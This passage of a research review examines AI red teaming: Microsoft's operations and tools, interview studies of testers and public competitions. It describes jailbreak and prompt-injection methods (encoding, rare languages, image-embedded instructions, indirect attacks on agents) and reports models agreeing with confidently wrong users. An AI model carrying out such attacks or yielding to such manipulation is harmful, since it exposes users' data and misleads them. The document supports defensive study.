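*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that both communities have made the practice too narrow. It describes red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that cybersecurity teams, and then AI teams, turned into a strictly adversarial one. Its evidence is partly historical. After intelligence failures, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge assumptions in their own side's plans. Israel created a military intelligence unit for a similar purpose after the Yom Kippur War of 1973. People who do this kind of work question their colleagues' assumptions and may never attack anything.

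Majumdar and colleagues say that AI red teams look mainly for flaws in models and neglect the products, users and institutions around them. They also think that testing a system only after a company has built it fails to serve much of red teaming's purpose. They propose "micro-level" red teaming, which examines the model, and "macro-level" red teaming, which follows the whole system from inception through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement.

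At inception, the red team would ask whether the pharmacy needs AI for this task at all, and what the chatbot must never do. A pharmacist might answer that it must never recommend a painkiller without knowing what else the customer takes. At the design stage, the team would look at how people use the chatbot, whether they might rely on it too much, and how it shows uncertainty. The team might discover that the chatbot never asks about other medicines. Before launch, the developers could then add the question or have the chatbot send anyone on a blood thinner straight to a pharmacist. Later, testers of the model could check whether it follows these rules when customers give vague or incomplete answers.

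This approach handles the warfarin case better than a search for jailbreaks, because it may remove the cause before anyone writes a test prompt. It also depends less on whether the user is hostile. Majumdar and colleagues ask both whether a system serves people's interests and whether it could work against them. They still want AI teams to learn from security, including its frameworks for describing attackers and its practice of monitoring systems after launch. They would have technical staff investigate the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulation, and subject specialists assess what could happen to real users.

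This definition is broad enough to cover almost any careful review of a product. A clinical safety committee, a legal department and a good project manager already ask many of the same questions, and calling all their work red teaming could add to the looseness that Feffer and colleagues criticise. Majumdar and colleagues partly guard against this by separating the two levels and by describing red teaming as only a small part of a more complete set of tools. The pharmacy would still need to state which level it had tested, because a review of the plan might show that the chatbot should ask about warfarin, but only repeated trials with the finished product would show whether it does.

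## How mixed teams work, from company reports and interviews

To test its chatbot, the pharmacy needs people to decide what to look for, attack the model, attack the software around it, judge the results and repair what fails. Companies publish little about how they divide these jobs. Microsoft has published the most detail. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that the company's AI red team had carried out on over 100 products by October 2024. Much of the other evidence comes from researchers' interviews with practitioners, who were often promised anonymity and who describe less orderly work.

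### Who does what at Microsoft

Since 2021, the team has devoted a growing share of its operations to looking for harmful output, but its testers still look for ways to steal data, expose passwords or run their own code on a product's servers.

The red team chooses its targets by asking what harm a failure could do, then working back to the ways someone could cause it. To do this, it needs to know what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a large model can often read a forbidden request written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and may answer it, but a small model may not understand the request at all, so the test would waste the team's time. The setting matters because the same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patients' records in another, where a mistake could do far more harm. The team agrees on categories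 of harm, such as hate speech and self-harm, with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

One operation shows how an attack can draw on both kinds of expertise. The testers prompted the model in a language that is rare in training data and got it to reveal Python functions inside the application. They then used a prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. The functions look harmless on their own, so a tester who knew only about models might have stopped there. Someone who knew only about servers might never have thought to ask for them in another language. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say whether one person did all of this or several people shared it, so the example is good evidence that the team has both skills but little evidence of how its members split the work.

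Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as the ones machine learning researchers write most about, and sometimes better. Many of the researchers' attacks compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's output, and use these to search for an input that produces the output the attacker wants. This takes a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. One simple attack was to write instructions across an image. The model tested this way usually refused illegal requests when they were typed, but often complied when they appeared in the image.

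Researchers' knowledge is more useful for measurement. In another operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders. A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary would not prove bias, so the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A security professional who is used to proving a flaw with one screenshot might not think to do this.

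Findings can be hardest to judge when the user means no harm. In one case study, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm. The team is writing guidelines to help testers recognise bad answers, working with colleagues at Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines will describe scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity. A tester with no clinical training could use them to make an initial assessment. When neither the testers nor their software can answer a question about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, the team asks a specialist.

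Microsoft makes its product teams responsible for fixing what the red team finds and gives them the resources to do it. After the test that found the outdated copy of FFmpeg, the video application's team updated the program and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. Models have no equivalent of this update, and Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and retraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect such rounds to make jailbreaks harder for attackers, but never impossible.

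When other teams make the repairs, the testers don't have to defend their own fixes. But a red team's report is only useful if someone acts on it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give figures for how many findings the product teams fixed, disputed or left alone. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write that it is unclear across the industry how many of the problems red teams find are ever fixed. All four work at Microsoft Research, though they say their essay uses no internal company information and reports no empirical study of its own.

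### How PyRIT and garak work

Microsoft's team could not test so many products by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free Python framework that automates much of the routine work. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the pharmacy's chatbot will explain how to get a prescription drug without a prescription. A test with PyRIT could go like this:

1. The tester states the goal and takes some opening prompts from a dataset or writes them. A language model can produce more versions.
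2. Converters rewrite the prompts, for example in base64, in case the chatbot's safeguards recognise only plain English.
3. An attack strategy decides what to send. One called Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal over several turns.
4. PyRIT sends the messages to the target, which can be a bare model or a finished application, and collects the replies.
5. A scorer, often another language model, decides whether each reply achieves the goal.
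6. The tester reads through the stored conversations and scores, and decides what to report.

Garak, which the chip company NVIDIA maintains, has similar parts under different names. "Probes" supply prompts that test for particular weaknesses, a "generator" connects to the model under test, "detectors" check its replies for signs of failure, and a report gives the results for each probe. A tester can run garak's whole collection of probes against a model, much as a network tester runs a scanner that checks servers for known flaws. PyRIT leaves more choices to the user, so it suits someone pursuing a particular goal, while garak is convenient for checking whether a new version of a model has old weaknesses.

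Both tools depend on the part that judges the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can score simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields. A simple detector that looks for refusal phrases could make a worse mistake by passing a harmful reply as safe. If the chatbot told the woman on warfarin "I can't diagnose you, but ibuprofen should help", the detector might count the reply as a refusal.

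Microsoft's team can also use PyRIT with uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4, which do not refuse to write attacks. Outside users may lack access to these and have to find another, possibly weaker, model that will write attacks. A small company may therefore not get the same results from the tool as Microsoft.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT moved their team from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. Practitioners in China were more sceptical of automated tools in interviews for *Organization Matters*. Of 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One of them said that harmful content often takes a human to recognise. But another, who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation for a test, had ChatGPT rewrite the examples he had collected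 into many versions. His whole team then adopted the method.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft built its tool for its own work and has engineers who can adapt it, while most of the people interviewed in China had to use tools as they were. Both groups successfully used models to write prompts, and both wanted people to judge the difficult replies.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human testers and leave them able to make real decisions about the work. Gillespie and colleagues warn, drawing on content moderation (reviewing what people post online), that a company that believes machines do the testing may spend less on the people who still do the rest.

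### Outside experts at OpenAI and other companies

OpenAI has relied more visibly on outsiders. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 experts to test the model. According to Gillespie and colleagues, they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. OpenAI said it began by guessing where the risks were highest, then tested those areas and adjusted as it went. The company therefore wrote the first version of the threat model, and its choice of experts probably affected what they found.

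*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies now organize red teaming. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network brings in outside experts from many fields for particular projects. Google and Meta have in-house security teams, and some companies reward members of the public who report flaws. Google calls its AI red team members "ethical hackers", a phrase from computer security.

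Outside experts can supply knowledge that a company lacks, but Gillespie and colleagues note that companies may offer them prestige, free use of models or the prospect of a job instead of money. Staff testers have more security, but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about their concerns. OpenAI's own paper on external red teaming, as quoted by Pendse and colleagues, recommends "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent". This recommendation does not establish what any particular tester received.

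People who run such teams acknowledge the secrecy. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a workshop for academics and practitioners, says that non-disclosure agreements often make red teaming opaque. The 12 people who signed it include Lama Ahmad, who leads red teaming at OpenAI, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's team.

Published exercises suggest that teams often don't combine the two skills. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a review of instructions to testers, sorts earlier work with human testers by their expertise. It lists nine works under experts in a subject such as medicine and four under expert red teamers, with only one work in both lists. It also lists 17 works in which people wrote the attacks and four in which they evaluated the results. Like the counts by Sinha and colleagues,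 these lists are better evidence about published research than about industry.

### What testers know and why they do it

The people who first attacked chatbots in public had varied backgrounds. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each one to suggest others. Their sample included a penetration tester, several research scientists, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Derczynski works at NVIDIA and created garak.

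Most interviewees did their red teaming in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some wanted to show that AI companies had less control over their models than they claimed. Others worked on professional red teams or hoped to be hired by one. They usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and shared what they learnt on Twitter, Reddit and private channels. One private channel was an invitation-only group for professional red teamers from any employer. It was an informal version of the community that Brundage and colleagues had proposed in 2020, but without the publications and shared case studies they had in mind.

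One professional told Inie and colleagues that their team had started with a methodical framework from academic research. When the team moved on to language models, it "went back to square one" and copied what Twitter users were doing. Its tools were made for systems that produced a number, and now the team had to judge text. This agrees with Microsoft's finding that simple attacks often work best. It also suggests that neither AI research nor security had the right skills ready when chatbots arrived.

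The amateurs were weaker at keeping records, a routine part of professional security testing. Most had no system for recording their prompts or the model's replies, though many said they should have one. One described his notes as a jumbled mess. A developer who receives a single screenshot from such a tester may be unable to reproduce the failure or tell how often it happens.

Later interviews with researchers show how training affects what people test. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of attack prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and cared about how much of it they covered and how often their attacks succeeded. The other two, who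 had worked on language processing, saw it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or replies that contradicted each other.

Nineteen of the 22 studied single prompts and replies, and only three looked at longer conversations. A single prompt is easier to score automatically and to compare across models. But a customer may mention warfarin at the start of a conversation and ask about her knee ten minutes later, and single prompts don't test whether the chatbot remembers the warfarin. Some of the researchers also had career reasons to prefer certain work. One said he disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little to the technology. That is understandable in a field that rewards new methods, but a company that wants to know whether its product is safe needs people who will rewrite prompts.

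Alvarado Garcia and colleagues excluded projects on security exploits or code generation, so their sample can't show how mixed teams work. It does show what a company might get if it hired only from this part of academia.

Adding a specialist does not always give a team the knowledge it lacks. In the interviews for *Organization Matters*, a developer of a therapy chatbot said that psychologists had advised his team on standard questionnaires for patients. The questionnaires worked well in a clinic, but users became impatient or confused when a chatbot sent them, so the developers had to shorten them. Even with expertise in both therapy and the model, the team had to learn from users how people respond to a therapy chatbot.

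### When a finding is unwelcome

*Organization Matters* has the most detailed evidence on what happens to red team findings inside organisations. Its three researchers, all at Syracuse University in the US, interviewed 17 people in China. These included company red teamers, engineers who did red teaming alongside other work, staff of firms that test for clients, and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience.

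Eleven of them said that testing began only after developers had built the system, and in four cases it came just before release. A serious finding that late could delay the launch. P7, a tester in the study, recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

Another tester, P8, worked on weather prediction software. His team got into the system through a back door, paused the sensors that fed the AI and made it produce false reports of disasters. Managers at first thought the false reports might make good publicity on social media, but then they grew angry and ordered the attacks to stop. According to P8, the team had found a flaw in the basic design that the defenders could not fix. A security professional would hope for this kind of result from a red team, but it was also the hardest kind for the managers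 to accept.

In these organisations, the same people often did the jobs that Microsoft keeps apart. One tester planned and carried out the attacks, wrote the report and suggested the repairs. Such a person can explain a flaw directly to the developers, and a small company may have nobody else to do the work. Another participant saw a danger in this closeness, saying that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the mistakes that this training would suggest, and become less inventive. But Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders working together continually may make a system harder to attack than a single round of red teaming would. Both could be right at different stages, since close contact helps with repairs, while a tester who has never met the developers may be better at finding something they did not expect.

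In some of these organisations, the testers did not write the threat model. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four testers divided a list of keywords between them and discussed little else. A team working from such a list could report full coverage and still miss the ibuprofen answer, which contains no forbidden word. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained the reasoning behind minimal testing. She said her company did not want to be the worst in the industry on safety but was content to be the second worst, because regulators would look at the worst first.

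Red teams also had less influence than the people they tested. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A bank's red team in a cyber exercise may also be small, but unlike an intern who finds a reason to delay a launch, it has a signed agreement and a senior manager who wants to know the result.

These pressures may not be the same everywhere. The 17 participants worked under Chinese regulation, and the researchers found them through social networks and personal recommendations. But any company that leaves testing until the end could face the basic conflict between a launch date and a late finding.

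### Exposure to disturbing material

A cyber red teamer who breaks into a payment system rarely has to look at anything upsetting. Someone who tests a model for harmful output may spend days trying to produce upsetting material, and more skilled testers get worse results to look at. Pendse and colleagues argue that this differs from content moderation because a moderator reviews what others have made, while a red teamer plays the part of an abuser or a racist and helps to create the material. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner for wrong answers. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner was not real, and those who communicated with her only by text still reacted, but less strongly. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine therefore plausibly gives a tester only partial protection.

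There is little direct evidence about red teamers. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who worked with potentially harmful content and interviewed 22, starting in the summer of 2023. Most were moderators or labelled data for training models. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming, and of these, four respondents and one interviewee did nothing else. Pendse and colleagues cite this research for reports of poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral beliefs. The reports are good reason to take the risk seriously, but they come from too few people to show how common these problems are.

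Anthropic had a better result when it measured the well-being of the crowdworkers who attacked its early models. They felt positive about the task on the whole, though their work may have been easier to bear. Organisers can warn testers about the content, encourage breaks and let them choose subjects they feel able to handle. But testers who choose their own subjects may leave the most disturbing risks unexamined. A company that wants those risks tested has to find people willing to do it and support them properly.

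Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers need to be able to step away from the work and get help with their mental health, and that Microsoft draws on well-being research for its procedures. They do not report how many of their staff needed help or whether that help worked. In the Chinese interviews, most testers worked for companies that offered no formal support, and one tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health.

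One of the two women in that study said that men at her company had done most of the testing for pornographic output at first. She said some of them found that it affected their private lives, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, and a company would be very unlikely to include it in a paper about its red team.

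Low use of available support does not prove that testers are well. Gillespie and colleagues point out that staff may avoid a counsellor because they fear for their jobs, have targets to meet or feel ashamed to ask.

### What each account has reason to leave out

Customers and potential attackers read Microsoft's papers, so the company has good reason to describe flaws it has fixed and to say little about unfixed ones or about arguments between the red team and a product's managers. It also wants other organisations to use PyRIT. These incentives don't make the case studies false, and several are specific enough for other teams to try the same attacks on their own systems. But Microsoft chose which operations to describe, and readers can't tell how typical they were.

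Interviews have different gaps from company reports. An anonymous tester can complain about a manager without risking their job, but nobody can ask the manager for the other side. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk. Inie and colleagues admit that their participants were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. The AURA researchers did not ask participants to name their employers, which protected them but made it impossible to compare a company's promises with its staff's experience.

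The biggest gap is access to industry. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked 16 people in industry for an interview, and only three agreed. Researchers therefore hear least from the testers whose work most affects the public.

The researchers are not entirely separate from the companies either. Three of the four interview studies have at least one author at a technology company; the exception is *Organization Matters*. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote the AURA study, the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, the paper by Pendse and colleagues and the workshop proposal. Bullwinkel and colleagues also thank her for comments on their paper. She openly criticizes how the industry treats testers, so there is no sign that her employer silenced her. But she co-wrote all four publications, so when they agree about the harm to red teamers, they should not count as four independent findings.

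Someone with access to a single company could settle much of this by following a year's findings from the red team's reports to the finished products and interviewing both the testers and the managers who decided what to fix, but none of these studies did so.

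## Public exercises and what their testers found

Public exercises are more open than company red teams. Anyone who attends or signs up can attack the models, and the organisers usually publish some account of what happened. The best-known exercises have taken place at DEF CON or as online competitions with prizes. Security professionals already knew both formats, and AI companies got testers they would not have thought to hire.

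### Why the two groups met at DEF CON

In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser of the first large exercise explains its origins. Machine learning security is hard to enter because it requires a fair amount of knowledge of both machine learning and security. People at the AI Village often complained that the threat models in academic papers did not apply to the real world. By 2022 more machine learning specialists were learning about security, but few people who knew the security culture knew anything about machine learning. The Village already hosted a contest in getting malware past machine learning detectors, which attracted a strong but narrow group of entrants. A generative model is much easier to start with. When the organiser set up an image generator at DEF CON in 2022, visitors soon began testing it for racial and gender bias.

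The plan drew on the convention's medical device lab, where Beau Woods had persuaded wary manufacturers to let hackers examine their products. Hackers there reported flaws to the manufacturer first and took public credit after the flaws were fixed.

AI companies were harder to persuade. A few showed interest at first, but none did after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and people began posting its failures online without warning OpenAI. The organisers' friends inside the companies understood the idea, but the lawyers and communications staff saw it as more hackers joining in the public criticism. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel the exercise.

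Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, a non-profit that promotes wider access to AI, revived the plan. He arranged a trial with community college students at the SXSW festival in March. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy liked the event because it matched the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and with its support the companies agreed to take part. Rumman Chowdhury led the design of the tasks. She had earlier run a competition at Twitter for finding bias in an algorithm, according to DEF CON's *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*. Under two conditions added during the negotiations, players would not know whose model they were attacking, and disclosure would come six months after the event.

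### The 2023 challenge at DEF CON 31

The Generative Red Team Challenge ran for two and a half days in August 2023. The organisers were SeedAI, the AI Village and Chowdhury's non-profit, Humane Intelligence. Eight developers supplied language models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the testing platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The 2,244 participants included 220 students SeedAI had flown in from 18 states. Crouse (2023) writes in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that each person had 50 minutes at a secured laptop with a randomly assigned model.

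Players competed in capture the flag, a hacking contest in which they choose puzzles from a board and earn points for solving them. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 tasks. Some would be familiar to a security tester, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number or persuading an AI "systems administrator" to give an employee extra permissions. Most of the others came from concerns about social harm and accuracy. Players tried to make a model invent a law, get a sum wrong, say that one group of people was worth less than another, or treat similar questions about a majority and a minority group differently.

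When players thought they had completed a task, they submitted the conversation for grading. In an earlier test at Howard University in July, the organisers needed about one grader for every five players to keep up. One person could do the first sorting, but the AI Village organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several of the submissions and concluded that final grades needed more than one judge.

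The players held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, and the graders accepted 2,702. The slides put the acceptance rate at 45.39%, but 2,702 of 6,384 is 42.3%. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports acceptance rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation. The article concluded that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into stating falsehoods.

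Players submitted only the conversations that seemed to have worked, so 76% is roughly how often a grader agreed with a player that the sum was wrong, not how often a chatbot would add up a bill incorrectly. The number of attempts also varied because players chose their own tasks. The credit card puzzle had 2,350 conversations, while the task about unequal treatment of minority groups had 191, so the event produced much less evidence about the second problem.

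Testers succeeded more easily in long conversations. The AI Village organiser recommends that later events limit the number of turns on the easier tasks, because a player with 12 turns can keep pushing one conversation until the attack works. With a single turn per conversation, the same player would have to try 12 different things, and the developers would learn about more than one line of attack.

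### What the organisers' report found

The organisers published their analysis the following year, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary. The most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary ways of getting a good answer from a chatbot, such as asking for a story. Players who spoke with authority could get the model to agree with them even when they were wrong.

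The report concluded that innocent users may do the same thing by accident, since people tell a chatbot about their opinions and circumstances as they would a person. For example, the pharmacy's customer might mention that ibuprofen has always been fine for her, and the chatbot might agree. This finding is relevant to the dispute over whether red teaming needs an adversary, because an ordinary customer can behave almost exactly as a hacker does on purpose. The report also found that models did not push users who wrote aggressive messages towards more extreme views. Mostly they matched the harmfulness of the message, which could still reinforce what the user believed, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange down.

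The report recommends that governments and civil society groups do their own red teaming to inform regulation and standards, so that developers are not the only ones who define and test what their models can do. It also recommends including the people who will live with the technology. It calls for more research on the conversations, which the organisers released to researchers, and suggests that developers use them to benchmark how often a model refuses or produces abuse.

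The conversations do not include the developers' names, so nobody can use them to compare companies. A comparison would have been unfair anyway, since some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others complete services with extra layers of protection. The five authors included people from Google and Cohere, whose models were among those tested. They say they worked independently, though they sent the report to their company, government and civil society partners for review before publication.

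### The 2024 flaw reports at DEF CON 32

For the second Generative Red Team, in August 2024, AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* asked for "real model evaluations", written up as reports, instead of the single bad outputs requested previously. CSET researchers who attended called the event "less flashy and more procedural". Its one target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and replies. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

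Participants had to find a flaw, which the organisers defined as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope stated in the model card. A model card sets out what a model is for and how well it performs, and the organisers had deliberately made this one's claims too ambitious. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes played the part of the vendor and asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the card.

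Suppose a model card says that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. A tester who gets one request through has not contradicted the card, because it already allows for failures. But if the tester shows that the filter misses most requests of one particular kind, the developer has something to add to the card. Most reports failed at the first stage of review, usually because they gave one example of a known kind of failure.

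McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who submitted a series of individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. After half a day, the judges raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. The new tier kept people interested, but it also brought in many jailbreaks that testers could mass-produce for $50 each. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying for individual jailbreaks. The engineer was annoyed again, but then learnt to demonstrate more general failures and eventually earned $2,350.

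In *GRT2 Review*, another participant, Farley, had to ask the panel what a model card was and whether he needed statistics. He then added nine more prompts and the percentage of wrong replies, and named the part of the card he was contesting.

A third, with a background in policy research and testing neural networks, noticed that the card's broad claims seemed to cover legal advice. OLMo gave legal advice readily, and some of it was invented. The panel changed the card to exclude that use. Finding the problem took no jailbreak, and it was one that had already harmed people, since lawyers had filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up.

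Judging was also difficult, and McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. Some replies were harmful only if the user meant harm, and others would be illegal or taboo in one country and acceptable in another. The software did not let participants label replies by hand as safe or unsafe, and the automatic scorers confused people more than they helped. But the system recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could hide failed attempts, and spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

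While reading the reports, the panel also discovered a fault in the event's set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it should have triggered a guaranteed refusal. Instead, the organisers had configured it to send the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. Many of the reported flaws reflected this choice to some degree, so it would have been wrong to attribute them to OLMo alone or WildGuard alone. The same problem could arise in any product that combines a model with a filter, which is why McGregor and colleagues want documentation to describe the performance of the whole system.

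McGregor and colleagues suspect that judging was manageable partly because the hackers had similar experience and sent in similar reports. A company whose chatbot serves doctors, lawyers and farmers would receive flaw reports from all three groups and need people who understood those reports. They suggest that a company unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

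### Competitions for prizes

Online competitions avoid much of this work by setting narrower goals. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early one, in which some 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote about 600,000 prompts. Each of its ten challenges gave competitors a template from an imaginary application. One template told the model to translate the user's text into Spanish, and competitors had to make it produce a set phrase instead. A program can check for a set phrase instantly, so the format can handle far more entries than a panel of experts could read. But the phrase is harmless, and producing it shows only that a user's text can override the developer's instructions.

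Later competitions gave the models tools that could do damage. Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, for prizes totalling $171,800. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the attacker had to get an assistant with access to patients' private medical files to disclose someone else's records.

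More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the organisers tested. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and direct attacks in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the success rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These results make the shortage of published research on indirect attacks look more serious.

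Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant to attack. When the organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark, most models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, the benchmark measures resistance to the best attacks 2,000 people could find.

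Automated judges made the first decision on each entry, and experts from the UK institute were available for appeals. Contestants could appeal rejections but had no reason to report attacks that were wrongly accepted, so some of the 62,000 successes may be doubtful. The organisers used a stricter automated judge when they chose attacks for the benchmark. Comparisons between models also need care. Gray Swan notes that two models joined near the end and received fewer attempts, and it withheld the names of seven models at the laboratories' request.

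A follow-up competition covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models, including members of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families, and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers gave the models different false names for each participant, so that people could not direct each other to a model known to be weak, and they counted repeated copies of an attack only once. NIST's AI centre helped to analyse this competition.

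It has since become a regular event. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with scenarios in which a fooled agent might leak private data, destroy files or make a payment. The report also describes a three-week competition against production agents, the versions that customers use, and calls it the largest and most realistic AI red teaming challenge to date. Reflection, an AI developer, is one of the competition's sponsors, so others should judge that claim, but testing real products would remove one of the main weaknesses of earlier contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan also relaunched its public contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models.

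Singapore has used public exercises to look for failures that English-speaking testers would miss. In 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held a second exercise for testers from across the Asia-Pacific region. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes attacks on a chatbot that was supposed to keep a phrase secret. Attackers working in English needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the phrase, but in Khmer the chatbot revealed it in answer to the first simple question. A single comparison can't show how much weaker models are in Khmer generally, but it is enough reason for a developer with Cambodian customers to test in Khmer next.

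### What the numbers can support

Most of these competitions report a success rate, and each rate depends heavily on what the organisers divide by.

| Competition | Accepted successes | Share of all attempts or chats | Share of a narrower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31 (2023) | 2,702 | 15% of conversations | 42% of submissions |
| Gray Swan agents (2025) | about 62,000 | 3.4% of attempts | 12.7% of sessions |
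| Gray Swan indirect attacks (2026 report) | 8,648 | 3.2% of chats | 12.8% of submissions |

These figures do not measure how likely a user is to encounter a failure. The entrants chose to take part, the organisers told them what to look for, and they could win money or a $4,500 graphics card by finding it. Prizes also influence which attacks people make. The 2025 Gray Swan competition rewarded the total number of successes as well as speed and being first, so entrants with one good attack had a reason to use it on as many targets as possible. Thousands of successes may therefore come from far fewer distinct flaws.

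The format is much better at showing that a flaw exists. A recorded conversation in which an agent discloses a patient's file proves that the agent can do so, regardless of who provoked it or why. A large crowd also finds a wide variety of failures, including ones the developers had not considered. For deliberate attacks, knowing that a flaw exists may be most of what a company needs, because a thief can keep trying and has to succeed only once. NIST similarly values competitions because they show how defences hold up against people who adapt.

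A company also needs to know how often mistakes happen in ordinary use. A contest could prove that someone can get the pharmacy's chatbot to recommend ibuprofen to a customer on warfarin. To find out how many customers receive that advice, the pharmacy would have to test the chatbot on a representative sample of their real questions. Even if nobody in the contest found the dangerous answer, the pharmacy would have only weak reassurance, since the contestants might all have been working on the credit card puzzle.

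### Whether the events are publicity

A well-publicised test gives companies a chance to promote themselves. NVIDIA announced its role at DEF CON 31 in *Strength in Numbers*, a post that also promoted its own safety software, NeMo Guardrails. The director of the White House science office spent an hour trying the challenges. A company could easily use a crowded public event for the "security theater" that Feffer and colleagues warn about. Even an organiser of the 2023 event later called it misnamed.

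*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, makes a different criticism, that the public can test only companies' existing systems and has no say in what they build. It asks whether the public is being protected or is "a resource being used". It also credits the events with teaching people how to live with these models and watch for their failures.

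The organisers defend the events in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* by arguing that developers can't foresee every attack, partly because people invent new ones after a model's release, and that computer security deals with this by letting anyone explore and report. They also see the events as training, and AI Village says the main aim of the 2024 event was to teach how professionals evaluate models.

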